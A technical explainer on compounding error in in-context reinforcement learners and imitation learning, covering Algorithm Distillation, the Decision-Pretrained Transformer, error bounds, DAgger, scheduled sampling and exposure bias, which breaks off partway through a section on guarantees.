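# Compounding error in sequence-model policies that act on self-generated histories

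## What changes when a learner acts on its own history?

In machine learning, compounding error occurs when a program makes decisions in sequence and each mistake changes the situation in which it makes the next decision. Later mistakes become more likely, and the total loss grows faster than the length of the run. The problem is best known from imitation learning, in which a program learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. It takes a particular form in in-context learners, which are sequence models, usually transformers (the kind of network behind today's chatbots), whose weights stay fixed after training. They still improve on a new task because they read a growing record of their own attempts. Developers usually train such a model on records produced by another algorithm. Once the model runs by itself, it produces the record, so a bad early choice becomes part of the input to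 every later one. The effect of the mistake sometimes disappears within a few steps and sometimes ruins the run, and it is hard to predict which will happen, and when.

### Bandits, episodes and histories

The simplest task in which this can go wrong is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines that look identical but pay differently. In the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an algorithm has a fixed number of actions, or arms, and rounds. In each round it picks one arm and observes only that arm's reward. A news site that picks a headline for each visitor and counts the clicks faces a bandit problem. Because the rewards of the other arms stay hidden, the algorithm has to explore by pulling arms about which it has little evidence, in rounds it could have used to pull the arm that looks best so far. Regret measures the algorithm's performance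 as the expected reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm.

Most tasks have more structure than a bandit. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a task called Dark Room, in which an agent must find a hidden goal square on a 9 × 9 grid. At each step the agent observes its own coordinates, moves one square or stays put, and receives a reward of 1 on the goal and 0 elsewhere. The episode ends after 20 steps, and the agent returns to the centre of the room while the goal stays in the same place.

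A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, or into a probability for each action. A policy that reads only the current coordinates can do no better in the tenth episode of Dark Room than in the first, since nothing in its input records where the reward turned up. A policy that reads its history can. Write the history at step $t$ as

$$H_t = (o_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, o_t),$$

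with $o$ for observations, $a$ for actions and $r$ for rewards. Laskin and colleagues call a policy of this kind an algorithm, provided that the history is long enough to span several episodes, and the word fits. A hand-written learning method is also a map from everything that has happened so far to the next action.

Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, ordinarily changes a network's weights after each batch of experience. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the weights frozen, and the network adapts using the history in its input. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this kind of learning by whether performance improves as information about the task accumulates in the input. The survey traces the idea to 2016, when two groups trained networks with memory across many tasks and found that the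 networks adapted to new tasks without further training. It credits the term to Laskin and colleagues.

### Algorithm Distillation

The method in the 2022 paper has three stages. In the first, the researchers draw many tasks at random and run an ordinary learning algorithm, called the source algorithm, from scratch on each one. They save every observation, action and reward, from the poor early attempts to the competent later ones, and call each saved record a learning history. For Dark Room they collected 2,000 histories from A3C, which adjusts a network's weights by gradient steps. For a ten-armed bandit the source algorithm was UCB, which chooses arms with a short formula.

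In the second stage they train a causal transformer, a network that computes its prediction at each point of a sequence from the earlier points alone. Its job is to predict the next recorded action. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t} \log P_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid H_t^{(n)}\right),$$

where $n$ runs over tasks, $t$ over steps, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the action the source algorithm actually took. That action is the target action. This is behaviour cloning, supervised training on recorded actions without any interaction, except that the thing to clone is a learner rather than a finished expert. The source gets better as its history goes on, so a model can predict its actions accurately only by working out from the context how far the source has come and what a slightly better policy would do next. That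 requires a long view. The cost of running a transformer rises with the square of its input length, so Laskin and colleagues trained on stretches cut from random points of the histories, each long enough to cover several episodes. The length of the stretch sets the context window, the most recent part of the history that the model can read.

During this stage, the model's outputs never enter its input. If it gives most of its probability to a foolish move at step 40, the loss goes up a little, but its input at step 41 contains the sensible move that the source made.

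The third stage is the rollout, one run of the policy in an environment with each action fed back into the input. The researchers draw a new task, start with an empty queue, and let the transformer act. Each observation, action and reward goes into the queue, and when the queue is full, the oldest entries drop out. The model receives no demonstrations or weight updates. From the second step on, its input includes its own earlier actions and their results.

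### Predicting the best action instead

Copying a learning algorithm puts a ceiling on the copy, or at least a strong pull towards the original. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, kept the supervised training and changed the target. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer reads a set of recorded interactions $D$ from some task, together with a query state $s$, and predicts the optimal action $a^*$ for that state. Its loss adds up the prediction errors over growing portions of the same record, with $D_j$ for the first $j$ interactions:

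$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log M_\theta\!\left(a^* \mid s, D_j\right).$$

The model has to predict the best action after each interaction, and early in the history the most it can do is spread its probability over the candidate actions.

Somebody has to supply $a^*$. In simulated tasks that is easy, because whoever built the simulator knows where the goal is or which arm pays most. A teacher with access to such hidden facts is a privileged expert. (Where nobody knows the answer, Lee and colleagues suggest running a slow but reliable learning algorithm on each training task first and taking its final policy as the teacher.)

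The recorded interactions can come from any source, such as random behaviour, an expert or a run of some algorithm. For their five-armed bandits, Lee and colleagues first drew a random set of frequencies for the arms and then sampled up to 500 pulls at those frequencies. Such a record shows no learning, because the last pull is no better informed than the first. When deployed on a new task, the model starts with an empty record. It samples each action from its own predictions, and each episode is added to the record when it ends.

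Lee and colleagues list as one source of mismatch that the records a model receives at test time can differ from the training records, especially when the model collects them itself. They expected that enough variety in the training data would make the model robust to this "to some extent".

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) puts both designs in one framework, where one algorithm produces the history and a possibly different one provides the target. In Algorithm Distillation, the same algorithm does both. In the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the target comes from an expert that knows the task, and the history comes from whatever data was available.

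### The field in 2025 and 2026

A 2025 survey of in-context reinforcement learning by Moeini and colleagues divides the work into supervised pretraining, which includes both of the designs above, and reinforcement pretraining. In reinforcement pretraining, the model acts in many simulated tasks during training, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its weights to raise the reward. A model trained this way reads histories it generated itself from the start, so the mismatch described here is mainly a problem for supervised pretraining. Supervised pretraining is attractive because it is simple, requiring only stored data and an ordinary prediction loss.

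Algorithm Distillation uses long context windows, which take a lot of compute. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) replaces them with a pair of transformers that repeatedly compresses the past into a fixed-size memory. This method generally matches or beats the original with much shorter contexts. The model still acts on its own history, though, and a mistake that survives compression can stay in memory long after it would have dropped out of a sliding window.

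Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, define the field more broadly to include agents that retrieve old episodes from a store and language-model agents whose later decisions depend on feedback. They argue that the usual tests, which use held-out tasks and longer prompts, do not establish whether an agent can discard outdated evidence. They are concerned with environments that change partway through. The case here is narrower: the environment stays fixed and new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, but the inputs still change.

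### One line of difference

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, wrote out both situations for a class of problems that includes bandits and pricing. Let $f$ be the source algorithm, or whatever rule produced the actions in the training records. In the notation used above:

| | Training history | Deployment history |
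|---|---|---|
| Task | random draw from the task distribution | random draw from the same distribution |
| Observation | the task yields $o_t$ | the task yields $o_t$ |
| Action | $a_t = f(H_t)$ | $a_t = \mathrm{model}(H_t)$ |
| Reward | the task yields $r_t$, given $o_t$ and $a_t$ | the task yields $r_t$, given $o_t$ and $a_t$ |
| Next input | $H_{t+1} = (H_t, a_t, r_t, o_{t+1})$ | $H_{t+1} = (H_t, a_t, r_t, o_{t+1})$ |

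Only the action row differs. But the last row copies the action into the next input, so after the first step the model's entire input may have an unfamiliar distribution.

The same thing is visible in the probability of a whole history. Lin and colleagues write it as a product over steps, in which each step contributes the probability of the observation, the probability that the algorithm picks the recorded action, and the probability of the reward. Divide the probability of a history under the model by its probability under $f$. The observation and reward terms belong to the task, so they cancel, and what remains is

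$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathrm{model}(a_t \mid H_t)}{f(a_t \mid H_t)}.$$

This distribution ratio measures how much more likely a history is when the model acts than when the source does. It equals 1 on every history if the two always agree, and it has no finite value on histories where the model takes an action the source never takes.

Training lowers $L_f$, the average prediction error on histories that $f$ produced, but a user cares about $L$, the average error on histories that the model produces. Wang and colleagues point out that a low $L_f$ does not directly guarantee a low $L$. The gap is hard to avoid because collecting the right training histories would require the finished model, which exists only after training.

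Statisticians call this kind of gap covariate shift, meaning that the inputs differ between training and use while the correct response to any given input stays the same. In text generation, where a model trains on sentences people wrote and then continues sentences it began itself, the usual term is exposure bias. A self-generated history is one that the learner produced, whatever the field.

The gap has a different cause in each design. In Algorithm Distillation, $f$ supplies both the history and the target, so a perfect copy would make the two columns of the table identical. All of the mismatch therefore comes from imperfect copying.

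Even a flawless Decision-Pretrained Transformer acts differently from $f$. The random rule that generated the five-armed bandit records fixed how often it would pull each arm before seeing any rewards, whereas a model that predicts the best arm changes its pulls as it observes rewards. Wang and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which a model whose histories and targets both come from one hand-designed algorithm can at best imitate that algorithm, while training on better targets creates a mismatch between the model's actions and those in its training histories.

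### Three arms

A bandit with three arms is enough to show the gap at work. Let the source algorithm be UCB, short for upper confidence bound, in the version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed. It starts by pulling each arm once. From then on it pulls the arm $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar r_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}},$$

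where $\bar r_i$ is the average reward from arm $i$ so far, $n_i$ the number of times the algorithm has pulled it, and $n$ the total number of pulls. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for an arm with few pulls and shrinks as evidence comes in, so a neglected arm eventually gets another try. Auer and colleagues proved that the regret of this rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls.

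Suppose the arms pay 1 with probability 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, and otherwise 0. Here is one history that UCB could produce, next to the start of a history from a model trained on many UCB records:

| | Pull 1 | Pull 2 | Pull 3 | Pull 4 | Pull 5 | Pull 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | arm 1, reward 0 | arm 2, reward 1 | arm 3, reward 0 | arm 2, reward 1 | arm 2, reward 0 | arm 1 |
| Model | arm 1, reward 0 | arm 1, reward 0 | ? | | | |

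In the UCB row, the formula gives every arm the same bonus, 1.48, after three pulls, and arm 2 leads because it is the only one that has given a reward. After five pulls, arm 2 has an average of 0.67 and a bonus of 1.04, for a total of 1.70, while arms 1 and 3 have averages of 0 and bonuses of 1.79. UCB therefore returns to arm 1, which ties with arm 3 but has the lower number.

The model's row begins with a slip, which can happen because a trained network seldom puts all of its probability on one action. If it gives 98% to arm 2 and 1% to each of the others at the second pull, one rollout in a hundred opens with arm 1 twice. No UCB record opens that way, whatever the rewards. A source that always starts in the order 1, 2, 3 produces only one of the 27 possible sequences for the first three pulls. Shuffling the order from run to run would raise that to six, none of which repeats an arm. With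 ten arms, as in the bandit on which Laskin and colleagues distilled UCB, even a shuffled first pass covers only about one in 2,800 of the possible sequences for the first ten pulls.

UCB is deterministic once the order and tie-breaking are fixed, so any pull after the opening that differs from UCB's choice also leads to a history with probability zero in the training data. This is less of a problem when the source acts partly at random. The A3C histories from Dark Room, for example, begin with near-random behaviour, so they include odd moves, especially in the early episodes.

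At the third pull, arms 2 and 3 are both untried, so UCB would pull one of them. But the training loss never covered such an input, and more than one rule fits the records. The network might have learned to pull an arm that has no pulls yet, or it might equally have learned to choose arm $t$ at pull $t$ for the first three pulls. If the source always starts in the order 1, 2, 3, both rules predict every opening action perfectly and have the same training loss.

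After the slip, the two rules lead to different behavior. A network with the first rule pulls arm 2, then arm 3, and finishes the opening phase one pull late, which lowers its expected reward by about 0.6. A network with the position rule pulls arm 3 and leaves the opening phase without trying arm 2. The formula it was meant to imitate now divides by zero, and training doesn't determine what the network does instead. It may try arm 2 soon afterwards. If it instead divides its pulls between arms 1 and 3, it loses at least 0.5 in expected reward per pull, or about 50 over a run of 100, and its history keeps growing without including arm 2, the best arm.

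## How fast can small errors grow over a rollout?

In the three-armed bandit, the same mistake lowered one network's expected reward by about 0.6 and could lower another's by about 50, because the two networks behaved differently afterwards. The loss over a rollout therefore depends on how often a learner makes mistakes and how long each mistake keeps reducing its reward. Imitation learning researchers worked out this relation, with robots and game players in mind, years before anyone trained an in-context learner. The expert in their theorems corresponds to the source algorithm in Algorithm Distillation.

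### The quadratic bound

Take a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$. A learner $\pi$ trains on records of an expert $\pi^*$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate, meaning the probability, averaged over the steps of the expert's own runs, that the learner would choose a different action from the expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of $T$:

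$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The bound has a short proof when the expert is deterministic. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the error rate at step $t$, so that $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$. Suppose the expert and the learner act in two copies of the environment with the same randomness. Both see the same inputs until the learner first picks a different action from the expert. That first disagreement therefore happens on an input the expert also sees, so the probability that it happens at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. Summing over steps, the probability that the runs have diverged by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$.

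Until the runs part, they cost the same. Afterwards the learner is on inputs that the expert's records may not cover, and $\varepsilon$ carries no information about its behaviour there. The proof assumes the worst, an extra cost of 1 at every remaining step. Adding up over the run gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i = \sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,\varepsilon_i \le T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\varepsilon_i = T^2\varepsilon.$$

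The middle expression weights each error by the number of steps left, including the current one. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half of $T^2\varepsilon$. The sum reaches the full $T^2\varepsilon$ only if all the errors fall on the first step, where the weight is $T$. The total loss over $T$ steps can't exceed $T$, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as $\min\{T, \varepsilon T^2\}$, up to a constant.

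The bound is quadratic in $T$ because it counts a loss at every step after the mistake. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the same proof to tasks that end in a single success or failure. The total loss in these tasks is at most 1, so the bound drops to the order of $T\varepsilon$.

### What 99% accuracy costs

Suppose that a learner slips with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step for as long as it is still on the expert's path. If it never recovers from a slip, it is still on the path after step $t$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and the expected number of steps it loses is

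$$T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-\varepsilon)^t = T - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If it recovers at once, each slip costs a single step and the expected loss is $T\varepsilon$.

| Error rate $\varepsilon$ | Steps $T$ | Loss if it never recovers | Loss if it recovers at once | Bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37.2 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 114.3 | 2 | 400 |
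| 0.001 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |

A learner that agrees with its expert 99 times in 100 can lose one step of a 100-step run or more than a third of it, and its training error is the same in both cases. The quadratic growth is clearest at the lower error rate, where doubling the run's length nearly quadruples the loss. At an error rate of 0.01, doubling the length only triples the loss, because most runs have already failed by then. The bound is also loose there, since it allows 400 lost steps in a 200-step run.

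Real learners fall somewhere in between. One that needs five steps to get back loses a little under 5 steps in the first row. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example that Kääriäinen gave in 2006, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It expects

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac12$$

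mistakes. This is the formula for a sequence of two symbols in which a slip turns every later prediction wrong until another slip happens to turn them right again. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$ it gives 28.7. Accidental recovery of this sort helps a little over 100 steps, and at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it hardly helps at all (4.7 against 4.9).

In *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015), Bagnell suggests that $T$ should stand for how far one mistake can propagate, which may be much less than the number of decisions in the run. In Dark Room, a mistake can't affect later episodes if the policy's only input is its coordinates. An in-context learner takes its history as input, so a mistake can affect later episodes for as long as the bad episode stays in its context window.

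### DAgger

Li and Zhang (2024) distinguish offline imitation learning, which uses a fixed set of demonstrations, from interactive imitation learning, in which the learner can consult the expert during training. Behaviour cloning is the usual offline method. The best-known interactive one is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced to remove the square from the bound. It works as follows:

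1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the records.
2. Run the current policy in the environment and save every input it meets.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done at each of those inputs, and save the answers. The answers don't affect the run.
4. Add the new pairs of inputs and answers to all the earlier ones, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Go back to step 2. After $N$ rounds, keep the policy that does best on validation runs.

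In early rounds the learner performs poorly and visits states that a better policy would never reach. To reduce the data wasted on those states, the method can let the expert control a random share of the steps, a share that shrinks each round. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often did best.

The advantage of training this way shows in a different theorem. Suppose that the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ on the inputs that *it* meets when it runs. Suppose also that a single wrong action, with the expert in control from then on, never costs more than $u$ above what the expert's own action would have cost. Then

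$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

To prove this, Ross and colleagues consider runs in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes, so the expert acts throughout when $t = 0$ and the learner does when $t = T$. Moving the handover one step later replaces one expert action with one learner action, at an input that the learner reached by itself. The replacement matters only if the two disagree, and then it makes the run worse by at most $u$. Going from the expert's run to the learner's takes $T$ such moves, so the total gap between them is at most $u$ times the sum of the $T$ error rates, which is $uT\varepsilon$.

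How much this bound improves on the old one depends on $u$. If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows linearly with $T$. An irreversible mistake can add up to $T$ to the loss, in which case $uT\varepsilon$ is as large as the old bound.

The theorem needs a policy with a low error rate on its own inputs, and the repeated rounds are there to find one. Training on everything collected so far is a strategy known in online learning as Follow-the-Leader. When the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a minimum curvature), the average gap between the successive policies and the best fixed policy goes to zero. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the loss of the best policy available in the model class, judged in hindsight on the data from all $N$ rounds. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds of order $uT$, ignoring logarithms, at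 least one policy in the sequence satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

This guarantee assumes unlimited rollouts in every round. With only a handful per round, the number of rounds it requires rises to the order of $u^2T^2$. The loss of a neural network isn't convex in its weights, so the guarantee doesn't cover transformers. Bagnell reports that the method often works well anyway.

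$\varepsilon_N$ may not be small, because the learner now has to match the expert on both ordinary inputs and the unusual ones it reaches, and a simple model may not manage both. Bagnell therefore states the guarantee as saying that either the supervised problem becomes too hard to solve with a small error, or one of the policies imitates the expert well over the full run.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space. A linear controller set the steering five times a second from a 25 × 19 pixel image. A controller trained only on a human's laps kept driving the kart off the track, three or four times a lap in Bagnell's account. More laps of data didn't help, because good laps look much alike and seldom show how to get back from the edge. DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images, each round, and after 15 rounds the kart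 no longer fell off.

The second game was Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The planner had full access to the game's internal state, making it a privileged expert like the teacher of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned player sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, a position that never appeared in the expert's records, and stayed there until time ran out. Policies trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck and covered about 3,000 units of stages that were 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

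### When the expert can't recover either

Both games allow recovery, since the kart goes back to the middle of the track after a fall and Mario can step away from a wall. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) gives a case where recovery is impossible, a car learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. If the learner drives straight off the cliff, the expert's advice from then on is to go straight, which is easy to imitate. The learner can therefore have a low error rate on its own inputs and still drive off the cliff. Over 100 steps, one disagreement at the edge and perfect agreement during the fall give $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With $u$ near 100, the theorem permits a loss of about 100, and this driver incurs it.

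*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows more generally that, for a deterministic expert in an environment with $|S|$ states, cloning from $N$ recorded runs loses at most on the order of $|S|T^2/N$, and that no method that queries the expert can improve on this in the worst case. The worst case is an environment built to punish mistakes, so it doesn't contradict the kart results. But it does mean that DAgger's advantage depends on the task as well as the training method.

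Bagnell mentions a refinement for tasks where some mistakes are worse than others. The trainer estimates the total loss that would follow each possible action if the expert took over afterwards, rather than asking the expert only for its preferred action. The learner then minimises this estimated loss. The method needs more computation and data, and someone must know the losses.

### Exposure bias and scheduled sampling

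Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on handwritten words, where a program reads a word one letter at a time and uses its last guess to help with the next. The program got 82% of characters right when it ignored the previous letter, 83.6% when trained with the correct previous letter as an input, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. The gain is small, and only one letter of the input comes from the model.

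Text generators take their own earlier output as input. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) wanted to reduce the resulting exposure bias. They worried that an early mistake would take the network to a part of its state space it had never seen in training.

Scheduled sampling starts with ordinary training and gradually replaces the true input words with the model's own. At each position of a training sentence, the network reads the true previous word with probability $q$ and otherwise reads a word drawn from its own prediction. In both cases it has to predict the next word of the original sentence. At the beginning of training $q$ is close to 1, because an untrained network would produce gibberish, and it then falls along a straight line, an exponential or an S-shaped curve.

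In image captioning, scheduled sampling raised the score on BLEU-4, which measures the overlap with captions that people wrote, from 28.8 to 30.6. A network that read only its own words throughout training scored 11.2. Replacing some true words with random ones from the dictionary gave 29.2, so part of the benefit came from exposure to any kind of error. Speech recognition produced the clearest picture of the mismatch. The network labelled each short slice of a recording, and the researchers measured how often it was wrong when it read the true earlier labels and when it read its own:

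| Training input | Error with true labels as input | Error with its own labels as input |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| $q$ falls from 0.5 to 0 | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| $q$ falls from 0.25 to 0 | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Its own labels only | 34.6% | 35.8% |

The network that did best on the training task did worst in use. The two columns come from different recordings, the validation and test sets, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold gap. Neighbouring slices usually have the same label, and Bengio and colleagues suspect that the network in the first row relied on the earlier labels and made little use of the sound. The network in the last row had learned to rely on the sound and made almost no use of its own labels, so errors in them had little effect.

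### Huszár's objection

This way of becoming robust has a price, which Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, worked out for sequences of two symbols. Let $P$ be the true distribution of the data and $Q$ the model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}[P\|Q]$ measures how badly $Q$ fits $P$, and it is zero only when they are equal. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimises

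$$\mathrm{KL}[P_{x_1}\|Q_{x_1}] + q\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_{x_1}}\mathrm{KL}[P_{x_2|z}\|Q_{x_2|z}] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_{x_1}}\mathrm{KL}[P_{x_2}\|Q_{x_2|z}].$$

The first two terms are ordinary training. In the last term, the model's input is a first symbol $z$ that it generated, while the target is still the second symbol of the original pair. The model is not given the original first symbol, so its best prediction is how often each second symbol occurs overall.

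Suppose half of the training pairs are AA and half are BB, so a correct model always follows A with A. Under scheduled sampling, when the model reads A, that A comes from the training pair with probability $q$, in which case the target is A. Otherwise the model sampled it, and the target is A or B with equal probability. The model that minimises the objective gives A a probability of $(1+q)/2$ after an A. If $q$ stays at 0.5, it generates an impossible pair a quarter of the time, however much data it has. As $q$ goes to 0, the second symbol becomes independent of the first.

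Statisticians call such a procedure inconsistent because it doesn't recover the truth even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Huszár thinks it pushes a network to memorise which symbols are common at each position and to ignore what came before, though he grants that such a network may recover from mistakes more easily. In the bandit example, the network that had learned to pull arm $t$ at pull $t$ also ignored its history, so it missed the best arm. He speculates that the good captioning scores came from stopping training before it converged.

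DAgger escapes the objection because the expert labels the input that the learner actually reached. In scheduled sampling nobody supplies a new label, and the old one may no longer fit. (The same distinction matters for an in-context learner that trains on its own rollouts.)

### Text models that recover

Text generators may not have needed a remedy for compounding error. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer on about half of a 100-million-word collection of Wikipedia text. They then had it continue passages of 100 words or more, which were either real text, the model's own writing, real text with the words shuffled, or random words. If errors accumulate, the model should write much better after real text than after its own, but the researchers saw no noticeable difference. Even after shuffled words, the model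 returned to fairly good prose.

They then measured the effect by dividing the quality score of text written after a real passage by the score of text written after the model's own passage. A ratio of 1 means that the model wrote equally well after either passage. Over passages of 20 to 60 words and five measures of quality and diversity, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 and did not clearly grow with length. Shuffled passages gave a ratio of 1.059 on BLEU at 20 words and 1.102 at 60, so the measure can detect damage. When the researchers left a gap between the shuffled words and the text they scored, the model recovered.

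The ratio probably understates the problem somewhat, because even after a real passage the model reads its own words as soon as it starts to write. He and colleagues kept the scored stretch to 10 or 20 words for this reason. A second measure avoids the difficulty by scoring only the prediction of the very next word. It requires the true probabilities, so they treated another model's probabilities as the true ones. The result was about 1.01 or 1.02. They concluded that exposure bias exists but is limited, and that it doesn't build up along the text.

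This result doesn't transfer directly to agents. A text on an open topic has many acceptable continuations, so a sentence that takes an unplanned turn can still be good. In a bandit, one arm is best, and pulling another lowers expected reward however natural the sequence of pulls looks. But the experiment does show that a network trained only on clean histories can handle the ones it generates itself. Inputs outside the training data don't by themselves drive a learner's error up to the quadratic bound.

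### What cloning achieves when the model class is right

The quadratic bound takes the error rate $\varepsilon$ as given, without explaining where it comes from. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from the training procedure instead. Two of the same researchers helped prove in 2024 that cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid error growth altogether. Laskin and colleagues minimise this loss in Algorithm Distillation.

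The theorem compares whole runs. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions, $D^2 = \int(\sqrt{dP}-\sqrt{dQ})^2$, is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no outcome in common. Let $\Pi$ be a finite set of models that contains the expert, and choose the model that gives the highest probability to $n$ independent recorded runs. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the runs that the chosen model generates satisfy

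$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length $T$ doesn't appear because training fits entire runs, even though the loss is computed one step at a time. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log-losses of all the steps add up to the log-loss of the complete run. If each run gets a single score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most $D$ below the expert's. If each step can earn up to 1, the gap is at most $T \cdot D$, which is linear in $T$.

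With a deterministic expert, $D^2$ also limits the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once in a run. For a million candidate models, 2,000 recorded runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.017, whether the runs have 100 steps or 10,000. This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, because the same total means a lower error rate per step in longer runs. The rate is less than 0.0002 over 100 steps and a hundred times lower over 10,000. It can fall because longer runs contain more examples, and a model that uses the same weights at every step benefits from all of them.

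A model that learns each step separately doesn't get this benefit. If it keeps a table with an entry for every state at every step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$, so the fraction of reward it can lose grows with $T$ and the total with $T^2$, in line with the $|S|T^2/N$ rate above. For real networks, $\log|\Pi|$ can be much larger. A network with a million 32-bit weights has a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 22 million, and the formula gives no guarantee from 2,000 runs. There are finer ways to count, but the theorem is better evidence that errors need not grow than that they won't grow for a particular transformer.

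### What returns when it is wrong

The theorem requires the expert to be in the model class. Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens otherwise, a situation that statisticians call misspecification. Let $D^2_{\text{best}}$ be the squared distance between the expert and the closest model in the class. They want a training method that guarantees

$$D^2 \le C \cdot D^2_{\text{best}} + (\text{a term that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}),$$

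with $C$ as small as possible. If $C$ grows with $T$, errors amplify. For the logarithmic loss it does grow. They construct classes of well-behaved models for which cloning ends up at a squared distance of order $\min(1, T \cdot D^2_{\text{best}})$ or more, although a much better model was available in the class. If some models give probability zero to things the expert does, cloning can fail completely, because a single such event makes the loss infinite.

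The $\rho$-estimator, a method from statistics, keeps $C$ constant for any rollout length, so the recorded runs contain enough information to achieve this. But it requires solving a nested minimisation and maximisation over models, which is impractical. A practical alternative is to smooth the probabilities in the logarithmic loss and add a cross-validation step, which reduces $C$ to order $T$, ignoring logarithms. The smoothing requires the expert's probabilities at each step as well as the actions it took. No loss that sums a penalty over steps can do better than order $T$, including the losses used in interactive methods such as DAgger.

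A different kind of algorithm might achieve a smaller $C$. Rohatgi and colleagues study this question for a simple family of models, in which a fixed set of features and a linear formula determine the probability of each next symbol. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm brings $C$ below a certain function that grows more slowly than any power of $T$. When there are only two symbols, they give an efficient algorithm that achieves $T/K$, rounded up, for any constant $K$, with a running time that rises with $K$. These results leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve a factor such as $\sqrt{T}$.

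In-context learners can easily be misspecified. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of an expert that uses the full history and a learner that doesn't. UCB chooses arms using the number of times it has pulled each one since the start. If a transformer reads only the last 50 pulls and none were of arm 3, it can't tell whether arm 3 has been pulled once or thirty times. No setting of its weights reproduces UCB, and collecting more UCB histories shrinks only the term that depends on $n$.

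## What do the guarantees for in-context learners say?

The whole-run theorem of Rohatgi and colleagues covers a learner that trains on the expert's own runs. Many in-context learners instead train on histories from one rule, $f$, and targets from another, the teacher. Three groups have proved bounds for this case, and the bounds differ mainly in how they measure the gap between the training histories and the ones that matter at deployment.

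### The algorithm that training aims at

A Decision-Pretrained Transformer can meet the same history in many training tasks, and the teacher's answer varies from task to task. The loss is lowest when the model gives each action the probability with which the teacher picks it, averaged over the tasks that could have produced the history. Write this average as

$$g(a \mid H_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{teacher's probability of } a \mid H_t\right].$$

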